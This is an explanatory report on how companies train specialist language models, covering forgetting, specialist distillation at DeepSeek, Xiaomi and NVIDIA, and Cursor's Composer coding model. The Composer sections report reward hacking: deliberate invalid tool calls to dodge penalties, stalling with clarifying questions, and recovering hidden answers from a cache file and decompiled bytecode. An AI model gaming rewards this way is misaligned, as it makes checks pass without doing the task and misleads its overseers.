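Equal replay means one passage of web text for every new example, which doubles the computing needed. Larger amounts of replay helped only slightly more. The weak penalty on KL(new‖base) complemented replay without reducing the new skill, while the stronger penalty eliminated forgetting but also reduced the gain in the new skill.

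These runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters, here less than 0.5% of the model's size. The 14-billion-parameter model still lost 20.9 points with SFT alone, which left it slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's starting score. Larger models forgot more in this experiment, whereas Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forgot less, and Shenfeld and colleagues saw no clear change with size. A company therefore can't assume that a large model is safe to fine-tune.

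Replay may be less necessary with RL. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used RL with LoRA to train a robot-control model on manipulation tasks, one after another. On two sets of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 points, and on the third it rose by 2.4. Replaying expert demonstrations gave worse results on all three, with losses of 0.6 and 4.5 points and a gain of 0.2. Without replay, the model also improved on tasks it had never practised. Hu and colleagues credit the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy RL, and report that forgetting rises significantly if any one of them is removed.

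Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used replay when adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. The training aimed to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of the command line. About 22% of the training examples were included to protect old skills. Some of these came from NVIDIA's published training data, and the original model wrote the rest.

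In the developer's own tests, scores rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on command-line tasks and from 93.6% to 94.0% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Instruction following held steady or improved. The training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Drayson compares the result with the original model, not with a 120-billion-parameter version trained without replay. The scores therefore show that the model kept these skills, but not how much replay contributed.

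### Do long RL runs stay close to the base?

Companies that sell specialist models may run RL for far longer than these experiments did, on tasks that the base model finds much harder. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL and forgetting is unknown at the scale of leading models. Their own mathematics gives a reason to doubt that such runs stay close. If a base model solves a task with probability *p*, the nearest model that always solves it lies at a distance of

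$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})=-\ln p$$

This is 0.69 for a task that the base model solves half the time, as in the worked example. It is 4.6 if the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 9.2 if it succeeds once in 10,000. RL may still find the solution closest to the base model, but on a harder task even the closest solution is far from it. Companies also have the most to gain from RL on tasks that their base models rarely solve.

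A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports this. They represented a model as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one that could move towards a new task. An RL-like method moved the second hump and left the first largely intact, while an SFT-like method drew probability away from the old knowledge. When they placed the new task further away, the RL-like method also began to forget. Two humps are a very crude picture of a language model, so the simulation shows only that RL's protection against forgetting can fail and can't be used to predict when it will.

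Long runs can also depart from strictly on-policy training, because a developer may save time by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this, but the results from refreshing the answers once per pass suggest that some delay is harmless, at least in short runs.

A large KL needn't mean heavy forgetting, as the Countdown runs showed, and the released models that Harmon and colleagues tested ranged from almost no loss to losses in every category. Low forgetting in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence about a specialist trained with months of RL. A developer that trains on many fields at once gets something like replay automatically, because the training still covers the old skills. One that trains only on code or contracts has to add replay deliberately, and its customers would need test scores from outside that field to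 know whether it worked.

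## Training separate specialists and combining them in one model

A developer can make one model good in many fields without training it on all of them at once. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, starting from the same base model, and then passes their skills to one general model. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, does much the same. In its own tests, the combined model did about as well as the specialists in most fields but much worse in web research. OpenAI brought the skills of its coding specialist into its main model in 2026. NVIDIA instead trains a single model on one field after another.

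### Specialists that write the training data

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early case, in which DeepSeek passed the reasoning skill of one of its R1 models to V3, a general model. A year later *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a version with a whole set of teachers:

1. DeepSeek starts every specialist from the same pretrained checkpoint. The six specialised fields are mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. In agentic work, a model takes many steps with tools, such as running code or opening web pages. DeepSeek also covers writing and general questions.
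2. Each specialist goes through large-scale RL in its own field.
3. The specialists write example answers, and DeepSeek trains the final model on them.
4. The final model goes through thousands of steps of RL on reasoning, agentic and general tasks mixed together. Rules score the reasoning and agentic tasks. For general tasks, a judge model applies a rubric specific to each prompt.

DeepSeek says the student was "only marginally below" the specialists after the third step and that the later RL effectively closed the gap. It gives no scores for this, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was or whether it closed equally in every field. All the training after pretraining cost more than 10% as much as pretraining itself.

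### Specialists that score the student's answers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also trains separate specialists but changes how the student learns from them. Each specialist covers one field, such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks or instruction following. It first imitates good examples from that field, then trains with the group-average RL method on the field's prompts and rewards. DeepSeek also trains specialists to reason at different lengths by varying the penalty for long answers.

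DeepSeek uses rubrics for tasks where no program can check the answer, and the model in training judges its own responses against them. RL improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with little human labelling, but the weaknesses that cause the model's mistakes may also keep it from detecting them.

DeepSeek then replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, a specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point, and training moves the student towards the specialist. Practising on its own text should also limit what the student forgets. The quantity to minimise is

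$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>E<sub>i</sub></sub> is specialist *i*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. *N* was more than ten. Read literally, the formula pulls the student towards every specialist on every prompt. DeepSeek's aim, however, is for the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code, and it sorts the training samples by teacher, so each sample presumably has just one.

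Suppose the question is 7 × 8 and the student writes "It's 54", with "It's" as one token and "54" as the other. In the simplest form of the method, each token's score is the logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's:

| Token | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.50 | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.50) = +0.18 |
| 54 | 0.40 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08 |

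Training makes "It's" slightly more likely and "54" much less likely. An answer checker would have marked the whole answer wrong, and ordinary RL would have penalised both tokens equally. On-policy distillation locates the mistake, which matters much more when an answer is thousands of tokens long.

The simple form only scores tokens that the student happened to write. Suppose that, at the second position, the student gives "56" a probability of 0.50 and everything else 0.10, while the specialist gives them 0.94 and 0.01. Writing "56" would have earned +0.63 instead of −2.08, so the signal swings widely from one sample to the next. DeepSeek found that such noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. In the example this gives

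$$0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.05}+0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.94}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01}\approx 0.75$$

whichever token the student wrote. The vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, and storing every specialist's probabilities would take too much space even on disk. DeepSeek therefore stores each specialist's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

*Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, uses KL in the opposite direction with four specialists. This direction penalises the student more for giving low probability to outputs the specialist rates as likely than for writing things the specialist is unlikely to write.

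### How much the combined model keeps

DeepSeek argues that on-policy distillation avoids the losses that often come from mixed RL or from averaging the specialists' parameters. Its description of the method gives no scores for the individual specialists, but Xiaomi published some for a similar design. Its model has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then distilled them into one student. These are Xiaomi's own results, in per cent, on the tests where the best teacher was a separate model:

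| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms part | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
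| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student finished slightly ahead of the specialist on five of the seven tests. It gained 5.6 of the 6.4 points available on software bugs, but only 2.9 of 9.2 on web research. One possible reason is that a specialist can only score the searches the student tries, so it can't easily demonstrate a better route. The web specialist was also the only one in the table trained with SFT rather than RL.

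On some tests, including the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, Xiaomi had no better teacher than the student itself. The student's score on that part fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi's own results for creative writing and web research contradict its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains.

The small leads over the specialists may not come from distillation. By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary RL advantage to each token's score:

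$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}+\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token at position *t*, and α sets how much the result of the whole answer counts. The first term alone would only bring the student level with the specialist, but the second keeps rewarding correct answers, so the student can improve further. Some of the leads are also tiny, such as 0.2 points on AIME 2025, which is much less than one problem is worth.

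### Training on one field after another

NVIDIA's first design needed no merging. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, took Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on a broad set of examples, and then ran five stages of RL. The first used human preferences, and the next four covered instruction following, mathematics, programming contests and software repair. They tested the model after each stage. The table gives some of the results for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, in per cent:

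| Test | After SFT | After preference RL | After instruction RL | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

Preference RL raised the programming score by 9.2 points, although its prompts included no competitive programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive reasoning that fits within the length limit. But the same stage lowered the model's score for following exact instructions by 13.6 points, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's by 20.8. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with qualities that people like, which can conflict with a strict instruction about length or wording.

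The instruction stage then threatened the opposite damage. A program that checks only whether a summary is under 300 words gives full marks to a terrible summary of 299. For the reasoning models, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two rewards:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(z) & \text{if the answer obeys the instructions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *z* is the reward model's score relative to other answers to the same prompt, and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. A poor summary within the limit (*z* = −1) earns 1.27, a good one (*z* = 1) earns 1.73, and one that is too long earns nothing. Arena-Hard still fell by 2.9 points in this stage and never recovered.

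Later stages did little harm to skills learned earlier, and Wang and colleagues argue that RL resists forgetting when rewards in different fields are mostly consistent. Results were much worse when they put the instruction-following stage before the preference stage in a model with both reasoning and instant-answer modes.

NVIDIA's follow-up model was trained on more fields. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that scores can fall as the RL tasks become more complex, so they added on-policy distillation to the sequence, using the best intermediate version of the model in each field as the teacher. They also trained on some similar tasks together. This brought NVIDIA's design closer to DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, although its teachers come from different points in the same training run.

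### Why developers separate the fields

Xiaomi calls interference a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. Yet Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw little of it in their six-field run, where more accurate answers received higher rewards in every field. The clearest conflict in NVIDIA's results is between a preference reward and a rule about following exact instructions. Interference may therefore depend more on whether the rewards conflict than on how different the subjects are. Xiaomi's results support this, since RL on about 120,000 coding environments also raised scores in mathematics and general reasoning.

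Training specialists separately also has practical advantages. A program can check a mathematics result far faster than it can run a set of software tests, so in a mixed batch the mathematics answers have to wait until the tests finish. Different fields also suit different answer lengths and training settings. DeepSeek, for example, found that mathematics can benefit from a weak KL penalty or none at all. Separate training lets a developer choose the length and settings for each field, and replace one specialist without retraining the others.

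Developers disagree about which arrangement protects skills best. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommended mixed RL to avoid the forgetting caused by training in several stages. In the same month, NVIDIA reported that its own multi-stage training rarely caused forgetting. DeepSeek has since abandoned mixed RL because it can cause skill losses. The companies used different base models, data and rewards, so comparing their final scores can't show which arrangement protects skills best.

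### OpenAI's Codex models

OpenAI sold a separate line of models for Codex, its coding product. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding reasoning and computer use* notes that version 5.3 had a Codex model but no general reasoning model. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 for both ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls it the company's first mainline reasoning model to incorporate the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. It says the version number is partly meant "to simplify the choice between models when using Codex".

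In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult set of software tasks, against 56.8% for the coding specialist GPT-5.3-Codex. The specialist scored slightly higher on command-line tasks, at 77.3% to 75.1%. On GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 70.9%. The older general model, GPT-5.2, also scored 70.9%, so GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities were not limited to coding.

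OpenAI doesn't explain how it transferred the coding skill to GPT-5.4. It could have distilled the specialist, reused its training tasks, or done both. GPT-5.4 therefore shows that the product lines merged, but not that OpenAI uses DeepSeek's method.

### What is left for a separate specialist

Specialisation can be a stage in building a general model, which makes comparisons between general and specialist models harder to interpret. A general model that beats a coding specialist may itself have been trained with another coding specialist as its teacher. NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter general model scored 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 42.2% that Wang and colleagues give for DeepSWE-32B, a software repair specialist more than twice its size. The NVIDIA model's last training stage was software repair, so the result is not evidence against specialised training.

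Some specialists remain useful after the merge. Alongside V3.2, DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning data and allowed to write longer answers. DeepSeek rates V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5 and Speciale as better than GPT-5, and reports gold-medal results for Speciale at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads. Speciale's longer answers and additional training data on mathematical proofs may explain much of the difference between the two DeepSeek models. For V4, DeepSeek also merged specialists trained with different length limits, so users can choose the longest reasoning within the general model.

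An independent company with a specialist model in law or insurance has some protection against rivals copying it, because on-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities. A rival can calculate these if the model's weights are open, but usually not if the company sells only the model's answers. The older method requires only written answers, so a rival could still use it if it collected enough of them. The rival would have more trouble copying the private tasks and expert judgements used to train the specialist, which it would need to train an equally good teacher of its own.

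## Cursor's Composer: a coding specialist whose makers moved to a general model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sold access to other developers' models before it trained its own. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding specialist that scored close to the best general models in Cursor's own tests and cost much less to run. Less than four months later, Cursor released a broader model that it had trained with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in August SpaceX bought Cursor. Most of Composer's published scores come from Cursor. The main outside test covers Composer 2.5, released in May.

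### The base model and the extra pretraining

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team trained the model. The team considered three open-weight models as a base: Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested them on answering factual questions about programming, reconstructing a file after a long series of edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Kimi answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, Moonshot confirmed this in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

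In effect, the team chose a base model for its knowledge. It ignored scores on agentic coding tests at this stage because later RL can change those abilities drastically.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens and then in passages of up to 256,000. It then did a short round of SFT on coding tasks.

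To find out whether the extra pretraining helped RL, the team ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave three versions of the model small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, then the same SFT and RL. The better a version predicted Cursor's code before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work, Rush says that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent. Three versions of one model are too few to establish "reliably", and a comparison at a fixed step can't show whether the weaker versions would have caught up with more RL. Still, the result is some evidence that a company building a specialist shouldn't go straight to RL if its base model knows little about the field.

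### Training inside the product

A coding agent works through a harness, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness its customers use. For each task, the model works on a code project inside a virtual machine, where it can read and edit files, search the code and run commands. Some of these tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a second copy of its production system just for training. The tasks follow the mix of requests customers commonly make.

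Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave one reason for this effort in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital. He said that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and will then try tricks to raise its reward. Cursor does sometimes depart from the real product, for example by checking tool calls more strictly in training to make the model more precise.

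The RL method compares several attempts at the same task, much like the group-average method, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose all four attempts solve the task, and small differences in style give them rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98. With the division, their advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two attempts had succeeded and two had failed. Without it, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01, so the differences in style have only a small effect. Dividing is likely to cause more trouble for a specialist with a polished product, whose developer rewards many small things besides correctness.

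Long tasks can involve more text than Composer 2 can handle at once, so it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to these summaries as well as the code. Summaries that omit important details tend to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely.

### Rewards for style, communication and speed

The main reward depends on the quality of the solution. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits that annoy users, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It added more when new problems appeared during training, for example when the model began putting long stretches of reasoning into code comments, or when it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

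Cursor also penalises effort, using this formula:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. For example, if *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first five units of effort add about 2.9 to the penalty, but five more after the first hundred add only about 0.5. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy requests quickly, but much less to cut long jobs short. The model learned to save time by making several tool calls at once.

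During RL, Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved. The team takes this as a sign that RL extended the range of problems the model could solve, contrary to the general pattern that Yue and colleagues describe. However, a rise over a small number of attempts would not be enough to show this.

### Scores on Cursor's benchmark and on public ones

CursorBench is Cursor's own test, with private tasks taken from its engineers' real coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The requests are also much shorter and vaguer than SWE-bench's. In one task, the model must find out why a program reports failure after its second and third attempts have succeeded, and the logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the model.

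The table gives Cursor's figures for March 2026, in per cent. Numbers in brackets are the other developers' own results.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |
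| GPT-5.3-Codex | 59.1 | 64.8 (77.3) | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 (65.4) | 75.8 (77.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 (62.2) | 68.3 |

Cursor ran most of the other models in its own harness, although Opus's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench comes from a public leaderboard. The choice of harness affects scores a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12.5 points higher on Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's own tests than in Cursor's, and the three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked in Cursor's run can explain only a small part of that gap.

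Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi, by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench gain shrinks to 0.7 points when measured against Moonshot's own figure for Kimi. Composer 2 therefore improved most on the test that most resembled its training. Cursor attributes this to public tests being too tidy to measure real software work, which is plausible given how short their solutions are. But Composer 2 had also trained at length in Cursor's harness and Kimi had not, so part of the 25-point gain must come from familiarity with the tools. Cursor publishes nothing that would separate that familiarity from better programming, though people who use Cursor benefit from both.

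### Learning from customers' reactions

Simulated tasks leave out the person giving the instructions, so Cursor also trains Composer on real use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company gives customers a version of the model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the parameters and tests the result for lost skills before releasing it. A full cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current model.

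In a trial with Composer 1.5, customers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These changes are modest, but they reflect what a software company wants more closely than a benchmark score does. The reward resembles a preference reward, except that people show their preferences by keeping or discarding work they asked for.

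Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by deliberately making an invalid call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say they fixed both problems by changing how they handled the rewards. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are waiting for a result. That seems right for failures that users notice, but they may keep an edit with a hidden bug for months.

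Jackson and colleagues also suggest that Composer could be tailored to a single organisation. A developer of general models without access to that organisation's sessions would struggle to match the result.

### Composer 2.5 and its reward hacks

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To create one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the tests provide a verifiable reward.

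This produced some inventive reward hacking. In one task the model found a cache file left by a Python tool, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Both took real programming skill, but the model used it to recover an answer that the task was supposed to hide. Judged only by whether the tests passed, these cases would have counted as successes. Cursor says it caught them with automated monitoring agents.

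Cursor also added feedback on individual turns. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. When Composer called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools. The model with the hint then served as a teacher for the same model without it, and training moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also use this method, called on-policy distillation, but Cursor's version needs no separate specialist because the teacher's only advantage is the hint.

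gentic.news, a news site, gives Composer 2.5's scores as 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 63.2% on version 3.1 of CursorBench. The second figure looks barely better than Composer 2's 61.3%, but Cursor had changed the test in between. On the new version Cursor appears to give Composer 2 only 52.2%, which would make the real gain about 11 points.

The site also reports that 85% of the total computing went to the additional training and RL. If that total includes Moonshot's original pretraining, as it seems to, Cursor used more than five times as much computing on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot did on its base. This is far more than the light specialisation Lambert has in mind when he expects later training mainly to draw out existing abilities.

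### What Artificial Analysis measured

Outsiders have found it hard to test Composer on its own. When the first version came out, Willison (2025, *Composer*) could find no way to call it except through Cursor's editor. VentureBeat similarly described Composer 2 as a model for use inside Cursor. Tests of Composer therefore usually measure the model and harness together.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested complete coding products on its Coding Agent Index, which combines three sets of software tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line tool. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 67 with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting, and OpenAI's Codex scored 65 with GPT-5.5 at a very high setting. Composer came first on one of the three sets, a selection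 of hard software repair tasks.

The general models did worse than Composer when Artificial Analysis ran them in Cursor's tool, the harness Cursor had trained Composer for, but better than Composer in the harnesses their own developers had built. This is the best available evidence that fitting a model to its harness matters, and it is also a reason not to read Cursor's internal comparisons as a ranking of the models themselves.

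A task cost $0.44 on average with the faster version of Composer 2.5, about a ninth of the $4.14 it cost with Claude Code and Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Someone who runs hundreds of tasks a day may well value that saving more than the four extra points Opus scored on the index. Specialisation made Kimi K2.5 good enough to compete with more expensive models, but it doesn't account for the whole saving. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion parameters per token, so it would be fairly cheap to run however it was trained, and prices also depend on what a company chooses to charge.

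### Skills outside programming

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* covers only software work, so it can't show whether the training made the model worse in other fields. There is some reason to expect that it did. Continued pretraining makes a model imitate existing text, and DeepSeek's small model lost about half its programming score when similar training moved from code to mathematics. Cursor used a KL penalty during RL, but if its reference was the model just before RL, the penalty could not restore anything lost in the extra pretraining.

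Giving Kimi K2.5 and Composer the same tests in law, medicine and general knowledge would answer the question fairly cheaply. Cursor had little commercial reason to do this because its customers were buying help with code. They also needed the model to explain its work and follow instructions, and Cursor tested those skills separately, in coding sessions.

### The move to Grok

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports from a company event in June that the new model was about the same size as the leading Claude and GPT models, used ten to twenty times as much compute as earlier Cursor models, and was meant for more than coding.

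Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, as the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 as "a coding specialist", but it made Grok 4.5's training data "deliberately broader", adding scientific problems, research papers and other professional work. It also broadened the RL tasks. SpaceXAI still pitched the model more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

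Cursor left CursorBench, its private test, out of its main comparison for Grok 4.5 because the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. Keeping a test private avoids the leaks that affect public tests, but it can still leak into training data from inside the company that owns it.

The next version, Grok 4.6, followed on 12 August. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, its training included RL on knowledge work, general coding and specialised areas such as computer-aided design. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* gives scores for the later Grok 4.7 in other professions. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning, Grok 4.7 scored 56.7%, against 48.5% for Grok 4.6 and 62.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On Harvey's benchmark of legal work, it scored 19.6%, against 6.7% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was ahead on CursorBench, 51.8% to 46.3%. These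 are the company's own figures, and they don't include Composer, so we can't tell from them how much the broader training added outside coding.

SpaceX first became involved in April, when it obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together. It chose to buy, and Cursor (2026) announced the completed sale on 14 August, naming access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" as the main benefit. GPUs are the processors that train and run AI models. According to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026), the two companies then merged their product and machine-learning teams. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the Cursor editor became Grok Build on 30 November. It still offers models from Anthropic and Google, and for now from OpenAI, which had planned to withdraw.

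Composer's position is less clear. Cursor removed Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 from its documentation on the day Grok 4.5 came out, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded. Cursor promised to keep Composer 2.5 and release new models of the same size. The website menu on its August announcement of the sale lists Composer beside Grok, but Engadget's account of the November change doesn't mention Composer.

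### A success, or a stopgap for lack of computing?

There is a fairly strong case that Composer was a success. Cursor, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Anthropic, trained an open-weight model to score within a few points of their best coding products, at about a tenth of the cost per task. Both Cursor's own test and the outside one support this. Cursor also kept selling Composer 2.5 after it had a bigger model, describing the two as different "weight classes", which suggests that customers still wanted the cheaper one.

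But Cursor broadened its training as soon as it had the computing power to do so. Within weeks of releasing Composer 2.5, it was describing a model meant to go beyond coding, although The Batch had argued after the release that Cursor "doesn't need a generalist model", only one that solves developers' problems quickly and cheaply. If narrow training had been the best route to a leading coding model, Cursor would probably have used its new computing power for a much larger Composer.

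SpaceXAI had its own reasons to want a general model, which weakens that inference. It already had the Grok line to sell, and a coding specialist would have done little for it in law or finance. The decision may therefore reflect what the partners wanted to sell more than which training works better. Comparing the two models wouldn't settle the question either, because Grok 4.5 was bigger than Composer 2.5 and used far more computing, so a higher score wouldn't show that broader training helped. OpenAI's comparison of o1-ioi and o3 has the same problem. To isolate the effect of breadth, Cursor would have to train a second model of Grok 4.5's size on code alone.

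The two readings are compatible, and the evidence fits both. While Cursor had limited computing power, concentrating on code was probably its best choice, but this stopped being its main strategy once that limit was gone. How much cheaper Composer is than Grok 4.5 depends on which versions a customer compares. At launch, Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while standard Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 and $2.50. However, Cursor's default was the fast version of Composer, which cost $3 and $15, not far below the $4 and $18 for the fast version of Grok.

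Much of what Cursor built for Composer also went into its successor, Grok 4.5. The new model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents work together, and Cursor used its previous model to help build the training tasks. Those records were probably more valuable to SpaceX than Composer's parameters, which started from a model that anyone can download.

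## Teaching models expert judgement in finance, law and medicine

Cursor could use software tests to reward its coding model, but most professional work has no similar check. Developers instead record experts' decisions and reward the model for matching them, or list what a good answer should contain and have a second model grade answers against the list. Specialist models trained in these ways have matched or beaten general models at a much lower running cost, though mostly in tests run by the companies that built them. A serious weakness of the lists is that a model can learn to satisfy them while its answers get worse.

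### Bridgewater's document filter

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to sort the documents that reach its investors every day. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, describes how Bridgewater's researchers trained one on a service that Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, sells for training open-weight models. There were six tasks:

1. Decide whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional.
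2. Decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates.
3. Decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.
4. Decide whether a research document is all repeated boilerplate or also contains new analysis, and find the last page of that analysis.
5. Find where the boilerplate begins in a document.
6. Find where it begins in an email.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. They would dismiss a cartoon about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland and read a report on his threat of tariffs against China, though both touch on geopolitics and finance.

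Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For example, they asked the models to pick out which relevant news was also interesting, because a small company's share listing is financial news but matters little to an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best general model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further. The investors wanted at least 80% to trust a system in their daily work.

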